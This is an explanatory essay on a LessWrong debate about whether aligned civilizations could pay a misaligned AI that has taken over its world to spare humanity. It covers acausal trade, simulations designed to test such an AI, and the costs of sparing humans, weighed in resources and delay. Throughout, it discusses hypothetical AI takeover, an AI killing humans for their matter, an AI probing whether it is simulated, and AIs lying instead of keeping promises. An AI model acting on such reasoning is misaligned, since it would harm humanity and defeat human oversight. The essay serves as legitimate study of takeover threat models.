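# What aligned civilizations could pay a misaligned AI to spare humanity, and who would bid against them

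## The proposed deal and the ideas behind it

In debates about AI takeover, a misaligned AI is one that has taken control of its world and pursues goals its makers did not want. The standard example is a paperclip maximizer, which values only the number of paperclips in existence. It has no reason of its own to keep people alive, and it could use the matter on Earth. Several writers have nonetheless argued that it would spare humanity because civilizations elsewhere would reward it for doing so.

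In the simplest version of the deal, a misaligned AI that takes over here leaves humans one planet and keeps the rest of its reachable universe, meaning all the matter that a civilization starting now could ever get to. In return, an aligned civilization elsewhere gives AIs like it ten planets. An aligned civilization is one, human or not, that kept control of its future and has resources to spend. The AI loses the paperclips it could have made from Earth, but ten planets' worth of paperclips are made somewhere else. The figures come from David Matolcsi's 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. Matolcsi calls ten "obviously a made-up number" and would raise it if the AI needed more.

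Matolcsi says in a footnote that the deal is not a swindle, although the post's title suggests one. People in luckier worlds would give up planets they could have used for something else so that people in unluckier worlds survive. He grants that a total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of well-being wherever it occurs, should refuse to give up ten planets to save one. He expects the planets to come from people with a more ordinary attachment to Earth and its inhabitants.

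### Branches, measure and trade without contact

"Elsewhere" usually means in another branch. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of an event happens, each in a separate history, or branch. Suppose a laboratory fires a single photon at a partly silvered mirror and uses the result to decide a lottery. In one branch the photon passes through and a certain ticket wins, while in the other it bounces back and the ticket loses. The ticket holders in the two branches have the same memories up to that moment, but they can't send each other messages.

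Some branches count more than others. The weight of a branch or world in a sum over all of them is called its measure. For quantum branches, the measure is the square of the amplitude, a number that the theory attaches to each outcome. If the two outcomes at the mirror have amplitudes 0.6 and 0.8, the branches have measures 0.36 and 0.64. Ten planets full of paperclips then add 3.6 to the total if they are in the first branch and 6.4 if they are in the second. Participants disagree sharply about how much measure the paying civilizations have. Some also count distant regions of space, or universes with other physical laws. Matolcsi notes that it is unclear whether one can simply count worlds in an infinite universe, which is one reason people talk about measure.

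Acausal trade is an exchange between parties that cannot communicate, in which each acts on a prediction of what the other does. Suppose Anna and Ben live on two islands with no boats and no radio. Anna wants there to be roses in the world, no matter where, and Ben wants there to be tulips. Roses thrive on Ben's island and tulips on Anna's. Each knows the other well enough to predict what the other will do, and each is willing to plant the other's flower if the other does the same. So Anna plants tulips and Ben plants roses, and both get more of what they want. The trade works only if each one's choice depends on what they predict the other will do. If Ben would plant roses whatever Anna did, she would gain nothing by planting tulips.

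Each party has to do its share at a moment when doing so brings it no visible benefit. The usual illustration of this problem is the philosopher Derek Parfit's hitchhiker. A man is dying in the desert, and a driver who reads faces very well offers to take him to town if he will pay her from a cash machine when they arrive. Once in town he is safe, and paying only costs him money. But if he is the sort of person who would then refuse, the driver sees it in his face and leaves him in the desert. Updateless decision theory is the view that one should follow the policy that looked best before learning which situation one is in. Before the ride, the best policy is to pay, so a hitchhiker who follows this theory will pay in town, and the driver, seeing this, takes him there.

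The theory has unsolved problems. Wei Dai, who first proposed it, wrote in the discussion under Matolcsi's post that he no longer fully endorses it, though he knows of no specific approach he thinks is better. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reaches the same conclusion about the hitchhiker without appealing to earlier promises. He explained in the same thread that he pays at the cash machine because when he imagines refusing, he imagines having died in the desert.

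An aligned civilization is in the position of the hitchhiker who has reached town. Its own people have survived, and ten planets are a lot to give up, so it is tempted to keep them. The AI is similarly tempted not to spare the humans once it learns that its world is real and that it will never receive anything there. If it is updateless and its goals extend to other branches, it spares them anyway, because that policy produces more paperclips across all branches. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, goes further in the comments on Matolcsi's proposal, arguing that the other worlds need not exist for this kind of AI to spare humanity, as long as it gave them reasonable probabilities at the outset.

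The question of how much to offer the AI arises only if we accept that it would weigh such offers. The aligned civilizations must also keep their word after they are no longer in danger themselves.

### Simulated worlds and bare predictions

Matolcsi presents the deal mainly as a way to reward AIs inside simulations. The aligned civilization simulates many societies that are about to build powerful AI. The simulations must be good enough to fool a young AI, one that can take over its world but has not yet built far more intelligent successors. If computers can't run simulations that convincing, the civilization can set aside real planets, let life evolve there under a screen of false stars, and watch through tiny robots.

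Eventually a misaligned AI takes over one of these simulated worlds. To earn the reward, it must prevent anyone from building a dangerous rival and otherwise leave people unharmed. It must also rewrite its own code so that it will never harm them and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, and it must do so before it becomes smart enough to find out whether its world is real. If it complies, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten real planets, which it may use for anything except torturing sentient beings. If it harms people, or begins by testing whether it is in a simulation, the simulators stop it and give it at most a server to run on.

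An AI that takes over the real Earth has the same evidence as the simulated ones. If successful civilizations run enough of these simulations, most AIs in this position are simulated, and an AI that knows this will suspect that it is too. Suppose sparing people means giving up one planet if its world is real and receiving ten if it is in such a simulation. An AI that wants the most planets on average then does better by sparing people if it thinks the chance that it is in such a simulation is above one in eleven. It may then go on to conquer the universe. The further it spreads, the surer it becomes that its world is real, since hardly anyone would simulate something so large. But by then it has already bound itself to leave the humans alone.

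In the other framing, which has no staged worlds, the aligned civilization works out what goals misaligned AIs in other branches tend to have and which of those AIs would spare their humans. It then uses part of its resources to advance the goals of those that would. The AI has to predict that such civilizations exist and do this. Matolcsi says he wrote the post mainly to provide evidence for this. An AI that reads it learns that some humans want to go through with the deal, and can infer that similar people in luckier branches want the same.

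Greenblatt prefers this version. He thinks the trade requires a sufficiently accurate prediction of the AI's behaviour, whether or not the predictor gets it by simulation. Prediction may also avoid a moral problem, because a convincing simulation of Earth could contain beings who suffer. Matolcsi proposes a rule that every being the civilization creates should end up glad to have existed. He would like the simulated humans to be played by actors from outside the simulation or by figures with no inner experience. The AI itself cannot be an actor, because if the civilization refused to simulate sentient AIs, a sentient AI would know that its world was real.

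The two framings may be more similar than they look. Matolcsi doubts that anyone can predict a complex mind accurately without running what amounts to a simulation of it. Greenblatt sees a timing problem in the version he favours. The choices that require the AI to give up the most come during the takeover and just after it, when the AI may still be poor at predicting distant civilizations. If what the payers would do doesn't affect the AI's early actions, they have no reason to reward those actions. He thinks a well-specified binding commitment by humanity might help, if other branches or alien species make similar ones.

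### Whether the number of simulations matters

Soares and Greenblatt both hold that the number of simulations doesn't matter for one important class of AIs. These AIs have linear values, meaning that twice the resources are always worth twice as much, and they care about all of reality, not just their own surroundings. A paperclip maximizer of this type doesn't need to know whether it is in a simulation. Its real and simulated copies all reason alike, so it is in effect choosing for all of them. It compares the planets it gives up in the branches where it really won with the planets that payers hand over in the branches where they won, weighting both by measure. In that comparison, a million simulations that pay ten planets each count the same as one prediction followed by a payment of ten million planets.

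Soares illustrated this with an extreme case. Suppose that humanity survives in one branch in a billion and that the survivors simulate the AI a trillion times. Simulated copies then outnumber real ones by a thousand to one, and an AI that judged its odds by counting copies would be almost certain that it was simulated. Yet the survivors still own only a billionth of all resources, however many simulations they run. Soares first offered the case as a refutation of the whole deal, because he had misread the deal as requiring the AI to give up its universe. Greenblatt pointed out that the deal required only a single planet, and Soares withdrew the refutation but kept his conclusion about counting copies.

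Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter on Matolcsi's post, objected that an AI that has won can also run simulations, to reassure its younger self. Suppose humans win one branch in a thousand and run a million simulations there. If the victorious AIs run a hundred thousand in each of the other 999, humans run only about one in a hundred of the simulations, and a young AI can go ahead with its plans. Bushnaq doubted that such an arms race would happen, since an AI with a good decision theory would disregard the simulations and consider its chance of winning and the number of paperclips on offer. Matolcsi answered that running simulations takes relatively few resources, but a rival would also have to pay the AIs inside them. He did not expect an AI with linear values to outbid humans who would give many planets for Earth.

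The remaining case is an AI that cares about its own experiences and counts each copy's experiences separately. Soares argued that mass simulation is a threat against such an AI, and that a sane reasoner ignores such threats. Matolcsi denies that this is a threat. His simulators do not torture anyone, an AI that refuses the deal may still get a server to live on, and the existence of the offer is good news for most goals an AI could have.

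He defends the simulations mainly as a way to influence AIs that reason less consistently than his critics assume. He concedes the argument about totals for an ideal agent, but finds the commenters "weirdly overconfident" that the first AI to take over will be one. It might follow something like causal decision theory, which tells an agent to choose the act with the best effects. Such an AI has no motive to spare humanity merely because it predicts payments in another branch, since its actions don't cause them. It does have a strong motive if it thinks it may be in a simulation and about to receive a reward. It would value a million payments of ten planets more than one payment of ten million planets, because it would then probably be among the recipients. Dividing the same total among many simulated AIs takes few extra resources, since running the simulations uses little compared with the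 payments themselves.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, called the simulations "mostly a distraction" from the trade between worlds. Greenblatt added that an AI so easily moved by headcounts would probably lose everything to other simulators with their own demands, and humans would then have to bargain with whoever ended up with its resources. Matolcsi agrees that this probably defeats his more ambitious idea of getting such an AI to hand the world back. He still sees some chance for the modest request, since a successful humanity may be the first simulator the AI thinks of. The critics are right about the AI they describe, for which only the total payment matters. Nobody knows whether the first AI to take over would resemble it, and Matolcsi's precaution against that uncertainty would use very little of the payers' resources.

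### Where the idea came from

The first mention of the idea that Matolcsi knows of is a message Rolf Nelson sent in 2007 to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. Nelson developed the idea that autumn on a blog about what he called the AI deterrence problem, up to a December post, *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007). His central example is a puzzle in which Alice and Bob each offer to build a friendly AI. One of them will succeed, and the other will mistakenly build a pure reward-seeker modelled on AIXI, a mathematical idealization of an intelligent agent. Nobody can tell in time which of the two is competent.

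Suppose the competent one is Alice. In Nelson's solution, she announces in advance what her friendly AI will do if she gets to build it. It will build the reward-seeker that Bob would have built, give it the observations it would have had in the real world, and shut it off unless it treats people decently. The two then toss a coin. The reward-seeker will exist whichever way the coin lands, and it will receive the same inputs in both cases. It scores 1 if it seizes everything in the real world, 0.999 if it leaves people reasonable freedom, and 0 if the friendly AI shuts it off. It therefore expects a higher score from behaving well if it thinks the probability that it is in a simulation is above one in a thousand.

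Unlike Matolcsi's version, Nelson's relied on punishment as well as reward. He found a predecessor in a 2004 paper by the philosopher Adam Elga, in which a human villain, Dr. Evil, faces a similar attempt at deterrence. Elga concluded that a rational Dr. Evil should give in, though he admitted some discomfort with this. Nelson also proposed an "Open Promise" on his blog, under which humanity would commit about a hundred-thousandth of its later resources to whichever helpful promise a future AI judged best. He thought the idea had a small chance of success but was worth pursuing given the stakes. He noted that it could fail if, for example, the AI destroyed the world before thinking about simulations, or had been programmed to assume that its world is real.

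As Matolcsi notes, the idea reappears briefly in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) under the name "anthropic capture": an AI that thinks it may be simulated changes its behavior to suit the supposed simulators. Soares criticized several related ideas in a 2022 essay, "Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things". By Matolcsi's account, the essay shows that people with present technology cannot persuade a superintelligence that they are simulating it, and that they cannot buy half the universe for less than half a universe or pay the AI with resources it gave them. Matolcsi accepts all of this but objects that the essay does not address the version in which the payment comes from worlds where humanity succeeded and buys only a planet.

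A reader had suggested almost that version to Soares in the comments on the essay, and Soares had agreed that it might work but doubted that the survivors could afford much. He returned to that doubt in 2024, when he was willing to leave out simulations and ask directly whether surviving branches of humanity, or other kind civilizations, would "have enough resources on offer to pay for a human reserve here".

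## Why both sides could gain, and what share would be paid

### What the AI has to receive

Suppose every world contains the same amount of reachable matter, and call that amount one universe. A misaligned AI that spares its humans loses a fraction c of its universe. The aligned civilizations spend a share s of their universes on the goals of the AIs that spared people. The measure ratio m is the measure of these civilizations divided by the measure of the worlds they try to save.

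If the lost worlds have measure L, the paying ones have measure m × L. The AIs give up L × c in total, and the payers hand over m × L × s. An AI with linear values that counts all these worlds comes out ahead if the second amount is larger. Since L appears on both sides, it drops out:

m × s > c

Under the offer of ten planets for one, the AI gets back ten times what it gives up if the paying worlds and the lost worlds have equal measure. If the paying worlds have only a twentieth of the measure of the lost worlds, the ten planets come to half a planet for each lost world, so the AI does better by refusing unless the payers offer more than twenty. The AI breaks even on ten planets when the paying worlds have a tenth of the measure of the lost worlds. This is the same condition as the one-in-eleven threshold for an AI that may be in a simulation, because a chance of one in eleven means odds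 of one to ten.

Soares put the condition slightly differently when he responded to *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. If humanity survives in 1/X of reality and offers 1/Y of its universe, the offer is worth something to the AI as long as 1/(X × Y) of a universe is more than the AI gives up by sparing people. Here 1/Y is s, but 1/X differs from m because Soares compares the surviving worlds with all of reality, while m compares them with the lost worlds only. If the lost worlds make up the rest of reality, m is 1/(X − 1). For X = 100, that gives 1/99 instead of 1/100, which hardly matters. If humanity survives in half of reality, m is 1 while 1/X is 1/2, so Soares's condition requires twice the payment that the AI needs.

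Greenblatt replied with a conservative guess that evolved life controls about 1% of all measure and would give a millionth of its resources to save others from being killed. The product is one part in 100 million, so the AI in each lost world would receive about that fraction of a universe. Greenblatt thought this would buy a lot.

Whether it is enough depends on c. Earlier in the exchange, Greenblatt worked through the AI's options, assuming a cost of at most one part in 100 million and equal measure for the paying and lost worlds. If the AI ignores the humans, it gets one universe. If it spares them at that cost and receives a millionth of a universe elsewhere, it gets 1 − 0.00000001 + 0.000001, or 1.00000099 universes. The payment is a hundred times the cost. But if the payers have only 1% of the measure and the lost worlds have 99%, the same payment, weighted by measure, exceeds the cost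 by only 1%.

Offering a larger share can't always make up for low measure. The payers can't spend more than everything they have, so s is at most 1, and no offer is large enough if m is below c. An offer that meets the condition is better for the AI than no offer, but the AI might still prefer someone else's.

### Why the payers don't simply lose

The condition looks bad for the payers because, weighted by measure, they must give up more than the AI does, and the AI gives up at least as much as the humans keep. A payer with linear values who cares equally about a planet in any world therefore loses on every deal the AI would accept, so a total utilitarian should turn down a trade of ten planets for one.

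Soares made this objection in the comments on his 2022 essay, *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*. He asked why the survivors would trade half a universe of paperclips for half a universe of "Fun", his word for what makes a future worth having. They could have as much Fun by keeping the half they were about to give away. If both parties have linear values, such a swap produces no gain, and any resources spent arranging it leave them worse off.

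A commenter on Matolcsi's post made a similar point with the Thneed, the Dr. Seuss garment that everybody needs. If you give me your Thneed, I gain only what you lose, so the trade creates nothing for us to share. The commenter thought the same was true of asking an AI to leave humans the solar system, since everybody wants the matter. A better trade would involve something that matters a great deal to one side and little to the other. For example, an AI that learns about humans by running simulations in which they suffer might get almost as much information from simulations without suffering. People could give it a planet in return for making the change.

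The commenter also inferred that a civilization with 10% of the resources could save at most 10% of the other Earths. Matolcsi replied that this doesn't follow, because he wants to keep Earth much more than most AIs want to use it. If aligned civilizations have 10% of the measure and the lost worlds have 90%, m is 1/9. Each aligned civilization then needs to give slightly more than nine planets to cover one planet in every lost world. A civilization that owns many galaxies can give that much, and the commenter withdrew the objection.

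We can add the payers' side to the condition. Let v be the value they place on saving one lost world, expressed as the fraction of a universe they would give up for it if the two had equal measure. The payers gain if m × s is less than v, and the AI gains if m × s is more than c. A deal that benefits both therefore needs

c < m × s < v

If a payer cares only about the amount of matter in human hands, v is no larger than c, so no payment would benefit both sides. If the payer would give a hundred distant planets to save one inhabited Earth, any payment between one planet and a hundred could benefit both sides. Matolcsi wrote that he would give as much as a galaxy in the worlds we win to keep Earth in the worlds we lose.

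This assumes that the AI values Earth no more than any other planet. Matolcsi acknowledges that an AI with special plans for Earth or its inhabitants would be much harder to satisfy, though he expects such AIs to be fairly rare. A paperclip maximizer, by contrast, would rather have ten lifeless planets than one with people on it, and the trade depends on the payers preferring the one with people.

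### Whether more resources keep mattering

Today, most people value extra wealth less the more they have. Vallstrom (2024) cites evidence that well-being rises with the logarithm of income, and that wealthy nations gain very little from using more resources. Vallstrom argues that this makes cooperation easier, since those who have plenty lose little by sharing.

On a logarithmic scale, going from one planet to ten is worth as much as going from 100 million planets to a billion. If that gain counts as 1, an owner of a billion planets who gives away ten loses about 0.000000004. An owner with linear values would value those ten planets as much as any other ten.

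In the comments on Matolcsi's post, Wei Dai doubted that this pattern of diminishing returns will last. He noted that money has diminishing returns today partly because people spend it as a means to other things and use up the best opportunities. Future utilitarians would spend resources directly on what they ultimately value. If they want as many happy lives as possible, they can fill planet after planet and gain as much from the last as from the first. One part in 100 million would then be a much bigger sacrifice for them than it seems to us.

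Soares goes further and suspects that returns may increase. In his view, "one big universe is more than twice as Fun as two small universes", because two people can have more fun together than in separate rooms. If so, the survivors would have reason to keep their universe whole even if trading were free.

Even if value grows faster than size, a small payment gives up little value. Suppose value grows with the cube of size. One whole universe is then worth four times as much as two separate halves combined, so Soares's guess holds. Yet giving up a billionth of the universe loses only about three billionths of its value, which is three times the loss if value were proportional to size, but still tiny. The greater difficulty is that Earth on its own is worth practically nothing on this scale to a payer, who must therefore have some further reason to care about it.

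Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, told Soares in the comments on his essay that his guess seemed "astronomically wrong" to her. She said a tiny fraction of a universe would nearly saturate her values. To her, two rooms with a trillion people each are virtually the same as one room with two trillion. She reasoned that the benefit of meeting more people falls off quickly beyond the Dunbar number, the roughly 150 people with whom a person can maintain stable relationships.

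Leaving trades aside, Kosoy would choose a guaranteed utopia of 100 million people, including herself and her loved ones, over a gamble with a 99% chance of human extinction and a 1% chance of any outcome, however good. Someone who simply added up lives would take the gamble once the prize exceeded ten billion equally happy people. Kosoy would give up almost the whole universe to insure against extinction, if she could do so before knowing how things turn out.

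Another commenter thought Kosoy had confused whether she would enjoy other people's company with whether it is good that they exist. If someone were being tortured for thousands of years on a planet you could never reach, you would want it to stop, even if you could never meet them or find out. Kosoy answered that a person can care about everyone impartially and still put less weight on each additional life. But she agreed that her own preferences are partial. Things matter to her only if they have some causal connection to her life, and saving a million strangers is worth virtually as much to her as saving a billion.

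Diminishing returns explain why giving away distant planets would be a small loss, but they don't explain why anyone would do it for people in another branch, who have no causal connection to the giver. Kosoy's separate reason, in her answer, is that she would make a disproportionate sacrifice for faraway people so that they would do the same for her if the positions were reversed.

The same gap appears for payers without her partiality. They already have billions of flourishing planets, so if their values level off with the total number anywhere, one more in a lost world adds almost nothing. To gain from paying, they have to value the survival of each Earth as a separate good that their own success doesn't provide.

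Soares said he had some sympathy for arguments like Kosoy's and was "pretty uncertain" whether humanity's considered values have diminishing returns on merely cosmic scales. So his guess about big universes is not a firm prediction that nobody would pay.

### How many people it would take

Matolcsi observes that many people find it obviously worthwhile to save Earth in the lost worlds by giving up a few unused planets in the others. These people can use their own resources, so he doesn't need most people to agree with him or total utilitarians to contribute.

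In a rough calculation in reply to Habryka, Matolcsi assumed that things go well in the next few years and everyone now alive receives an equal part of the universe. He doesn't expect exactly this, but he thinks it may be a decent model. With about eight billion people, 80 of them would together own one part in 100 million of the universe. He chose that fraction because he takes it as an upper limit on the AI's loss from a year's delay.

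Eighty people is the minimum for m = 1, assuming they give everything. Matolcsi notes that more would be needed if humanity's chance of success is below one half, and that the AI should get some profit. If the payers have 1% of the measure and the lost worlds have the rest, the number rises to about 7,900. If the AI must also receive ten times what it gives up by sparing humanity, the number rises to about 79,000, or one person in 100,000. If a hundred times as many people took part, still only one person in a thousand, each could keep 99% of their planets.

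The shares people have suggested differ by a factor of a thousand. The table converts them into numbers of people under Matolcsi's equal division. The last column gives the measure ratio the payers must exceed if the AI gives up one part in 100 million by sparing humans.

| Share of resources (s) | Source of the figure | People whose holdings equal it | m must exceed |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 1 billion | Low end of Greenblatt's range for the payment needed | 8 | 10 |
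| 1 in 100 million | Matolcsi's 80-person example | 80 | 1 |
| 1 in 10 million | Amount Matolcsi expects people could raise quite easily; high end of Greenblatt's range | 800 | 1/10 |
| 1 in 1 million | Greenblatt's assumption about what evolved life would pay to save others | 8,000 | 1/100 |

These are guesses by people in the debate, not survey results. Soares doubts the largest of them, that a civilization would spend a millionth of its wealth on doomed species in general, when it could concentrate on those more closely related to it. He also suspects that if surviving branches of humanity could meet the price at all, it would take almost everything they have, and he doesn't think the deal would be worth it. But his pessimism about the deal comes mostly from his low estimate of those branches' measure and from the competing offers he expects, so we can't infer from it how much people would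 be willing to give if the price were low.

Dai doubts that future people would be willing to keep Matolcsi's promise. He compared it to a child's vow to spend all his future money on comic books and action figures, which the adult would ignore. Matolcsi replied that the adult would usually keep a vow to spend one part in 100 million of it on action figures. Dai asked why. The adult might feel that he owes something to the child he once was, but Dai expects future people to have settled such moral questions and to feel no such obligation.

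Both may be right about different people. A convinced utilitarian would have no reason to keep even a small promise if doing so lost more value than it gained. But even if Dai is right about most of our descendants, a few thousand exceptions could be enough to keep the promise, provided they own some resources.

The estimate of 80 people depends at least as much on how the survivors divide their resources as on how generous they are. Soares often discusses the future in terms of humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, meaning roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. If everyone converged on a single answer and spent the universe's resources on it, a minority would have no budget of its own. Matolcsi replies that a future without even a tiny dissenting faction, or one in which dissenters aren't allowed to act on their values, "doesn't sound very Glorious".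 That is a reason to hope for private budgets, but it isn't evidence that they will exist.

Matolcsi also accuses his opponents of inconsistency. Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky warn people that AI will probably kill their children. Matolcsi argues that if a billionth of humanity's future resources could substantially reduce that danger, anyone who would refuse to spend it should admit to caring mainly about the size of the future. This objection applies to people who give the warning but would refuse to pay, not to those who would gladly pay but think the offer would fail.

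### Recreating the lost people at home

Habryka thinks an aligned civilization has a much easier way to get what it wants than persuading an AI in another world to leave Earth alone. The civilization could simulate the lost Earth, or build a real copy of it as a reserve on one of its own planets. If the aim is to have more experiences of life on a surviving Earth, he argues, the civilization should just create them.

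Soares made the same suggestion about alien payers. He said they could "cut out the middleman" by picking a civilization that died and bringing it back, instead of making whatever the AI that killed it wanted. He saw no reason why working out who the victims were would be harder than working out what the AI valued.

A payer who cares only about the number of people would do better to recreate people at home than to pay for a rescue. Suppose again that the payers have 1% of the measure and the lost worlds have 99%. To save one planet in each lost world, every paying civilization must give up more than 99 planets. It could instead settle 99 Earths at home and keep what the AI would have taken as profit. Weighted by measure, those Earths would hold as many people as the rescue would save. If simulated people count as much as physical ones, the advantage would presumably be larger, because far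 more of them could fit into the same matter.

Another commenter used this to question whether the payers' values make sense. If they want at least one Earth society to continue somewhere, they don't need to buy another, because some will continue anyway in a large enough reality. If they want as many Earth societies as possible, they should build more of them rather than settle for one per misaligned AI. Neither aim leads to the deal that Matolcsi proposes. The commenter suspects that people have a deep intuition that there is only one humanity, and keep acting on it after accepting a theory in which there are many.

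Matolcsi conceded that this is probably right. He compares his moral uncertainty to a parliament in which different moral views hold seats. In his, common-sense views, which favor letting Earth's people go on living in the ordinary way, still hold far more than one seat in 100 million. He thinks every moral theory may turn out to be somewhat incoherent, so he is willing to devote a few planets to the common-sense ones.

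Another participant answered less apologetically and thought the common-sense view was simpler than the commenter had made it. Many people care about what happens in base reality, the world that is not inside anyone's simulation. If an AI takes over there, they want the people living there to survive. Payment can achieve that by changing what the AI does to those people, whereas making copies of them elsewhere after they die cannot. The participant added that most people would see no point in running simulations for this purpose but would find it quite normal to rescue aliens who would have rescued us.

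The answer depends on what someone thinks survival is. People who believe they survive wherever someone has their memories and character may be satisfied with a copy, but, as one reader of Soares's essay pointed out, those who believe survival requires the same body to stay alive will not be. Aliens who shared this second belief would have a reason to pay the AI instead of reconstructing its victims.

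Soares used this preference to argue against the deal. If a rescue in some distant simulation doesn't feel real or relevant to you, he wrote, a distant payment may not feel real or relevant to the AI. That could well be true of an AI that cares mostly about its own surroundings. But a paperclip maximizer with linear values across all worlds values a distant paperclip as much as a near one, so the objection doesn't apply to it. Humans can consistently care which people survive while the AI doesn't care where its paperclips are, and that difference makes the trade possible.

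Habryka's alternative would therefore reduce the amount on offer but might not eliminate it. Suppose it satisfied everyone except one person in 100,000, which leaves 80,000 people. Under Matolcsi's equal division, those 80,000 would own one part in 100,000 of the universe. They could offer a millionth of the universe by giving up a tenth of their share.

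## What sparing humans costs the AI

In the simplest version of the deal, the AI gives up one planet and nothing else, so almost any payment would be large enough. But the planet is one of the smallest losses. Keeping people alive may also delay the AI's expansion into space, leave it with possible enemies on Earth and rule out some of the surest ways of seizing power. The payers have to make up for all of these losses.

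### Earth and its sunlight

*The Edges of Our Universe* (Toby Ord, 2021) calculates how much of the universe a civilization starting now could ever reach. The expansion of space is speeding up, so even light leaving Earth today will never reach places now more than 16.5 billion light years away. About 20 billion galaxies lie within that distance, containing between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars.

The energy in this sphere, including the energy in matter, is equivalent to about 10⁵³ kilograms. More than two thirds of it is dark energy. About 98% of the matter is dark matter or gas spread so thinly between the galaxies that it may be useless. That leaves about 6 × 10⁵⁰ kilograms. Earth has a mass of 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms, so an AI that leaves it alone gives up about one part in 10²⁶ of the matter it could use.

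An AI would give up only a tiny fraction of the energy within its reach by leaving Earth its sunlight, which people often think of as the main sacrifice in sparing humanity. If the AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, it would have to let some light through to keep Earth from going dark. Earth intercepts about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts, or one part in two billion of the Sun's output. By Ord's figures, the stars in the reachable universe give off about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts, so Earth's portion is one part in 2 × 10²⁹. Even if the AI left people the whole Sun, it would lose at most one star in 10²¹.

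The AI also doesn't have to give up this sunlight early. A commenter on Matolcsi's post noted that an AI could put off killing people until it is advanced enough to judge whether anyone will pay, then kill them if no one will. Until then, it loses only the resources needed to keep them alive through its first burst of growth. Matolcsi's own terms rule this out, since the AI must bind itself before it is that advanced.

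### The cost of starting late

Matolcsi accepts that the AI's real loss from sparing humans might be delay. The fastest way to send probes into space may be to turn all of Earth into a factory, which would probably make it uninhabitable. If the AI has to build more slowly or somewhere else, it launches its probes later, and the most distant galaxies it could have reached move out of range in the meantime.

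Ord calculates that the radius of the region we can reach shrinks by about one light year each year, or one part in 16.5 billion. The volume shrinks by three times that proportion, so the AI loses about one part in 5 billion by Ord's rounding, or about three galaxies a year. The proportion is almost the same for any travel speed above 2% of the speed of light, although a slower AI can reach fewer galaxies in the first place.

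At this rate, the AI loses as much by waiting two billionths of a second as by leaving Earth's matter untouched. Ten planets would make up for a delay of only about 20 billionths of a second. If sparing people delays the AI by a year, and the paying and lost worlds have equal measure, each paying civilization must give more than three galaxies. A year's delay would still lose the AI very little of its reachable universe, since it would have to wait about 50 million years to lose 1%.

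In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (September 2025), Greenblatt says he thinks keeping people physically alive would probably delay the AI's industry by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. A month's delay would reduce what the AI ends up with by one part in 60 billion.

In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he suggests that the AI could build at full speed until it had enough industry to make shelters, which people would need because industry on this scale might boil the oceans. It would then move everyone into the shelters, pausing construction if environmental damage would otherwise kill people on the way, and resume building afterward. Keeping Earth livable, with more of the growth in space, would delay the AI longer, but he expects the delay to be less than three years and probably less than one. A three-year delay would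 lose the AI about one part in 1.7 billion of what it could otherwise gain.

Matolcsi suspects that sparing humans might cost the AI nothing. Before launching probes it can't call back, the AI would be wise to make sure that its successors will share its goals, and to think through questions about simulations and acausal trade. If that takes years anyway, it can build its factories on Mars in the meantime. Ord calculates that a year's delay is worthwhile if it makes the spacecraft faster, or success more likely, by just one part in 5 billion. But Matolcsi's argument works only if turning Earth into a factory wouldn't speed up the thinking, for example by providing more computers.

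The AI would lose more by delaying if aliens were also expanding, because they would take whatever it was too late to claim. Matolcsi assumes the nearest aliens are at least 100 million light years away, because if they were more common, some would already have conquered Earth. His upper limit on the loss from a year's delay, one part in 100 million, rests on this assumption. Simple geometry gives a higher figure. Suppose aliens surround the AI at that distance, and everyone expands at the speed of light from today. They meet 50 million light years out. A year's delay moves the meeting point inward by half a light year, so the AI loses 3 parts in 100 million of the volume it would otherwise have claimed.

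In such a crowded universe, the AI would lose far fewer stars a year than in an empty one, and they would be a larger share of its total only because it could never have had more than about 500 galaxies. The share is still the right measure if the payers' worlds are equally crowded. The assumed distance is less certain than the geometry because we can't check it by looking at the sky. As Ord explains, we would see a civilization expanding at nearly the speed of light only just before it arrived.

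In 2024, Greenblatt put the payment needed at between one billionth and one ten-millionth of the universe. The low end would cover five years of delay at Ord's rate, and the high end is ten times Matolcsi's upper limit for one year of delay.

One commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected that even a billionth of the universe is whole galaxies, each with billions of stars. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents doesn't spend 1% of the fruit budget on apples. In the same way, an AI that cares slightly about people may still prefer the galaxies. Greenblatt agreed that this is true of an AI that cares only about how matter ends up arranged, though he expects some AIs to care in other ways. This is a good objection to relying on the AI's own kindness, but it has less force against a payment, which would give the AI other galaxies in exchange for the ones it gives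 up.

Sparing humans would take few of the AI's resources, but that does not help humans if nobody pays the AI to do it. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence would not give up even small amounts of resources to keep a promise to humans when it could lie instead. It makes an exception for deals with parties that can tell in advance who will keep their word. The civilizations paying the AI would need this ability, which people on Earth today lack.

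### When a short delay becomes expensive

All of these figures are for a patient AI with no competitors. If the AI instead values everything 1% less for each year it has to wait, a year's delay loses it 1% of the value, which is 50 million times Ord's figure. Redwood Research lists such impatience among the reasons a small motive to spare people might not be enough. Greenblatt adds that an impatient AI is less likely to take over, because much of what it wants will have lost its value by the time it wins, and because it would be more willing to accept an early deal from humans. He also thinks it is unclear how an impatient AI would value payments made in other branches.

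Competition between AIs could have a similar effect. Suppose two AIs each double their industry every month and will eventually divide the universe in proportion to their industry. If one stops for a month to build shelters, it ends up with a third of the universe instead of half. No payment of the size people have discussed could make up for that. The loss would be almost nothing if the AIs could agree that both will stop, so the danger comes from AIs that are racing and can't coordinate.

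Greenblatt also considers an AI that has a reason to spare people but never gets around to it. He notes that human organizations are very bad at tasks that need very few resources and have nothing to do with their main work. An AI in charge of a huge industrial expansion might be better at them, and he thinks such neglect is possible but unlikely.

### Humans as a danger to the AI

An AI that leaves people alive also has to stop them from building a rival AI. Soares raised this problem in the essay *But why would the AI kill us?*. He thought that taking people apart for materials would be much easier than setting up surveillance good enough to catch every attempt, especially since people would try to evade it.

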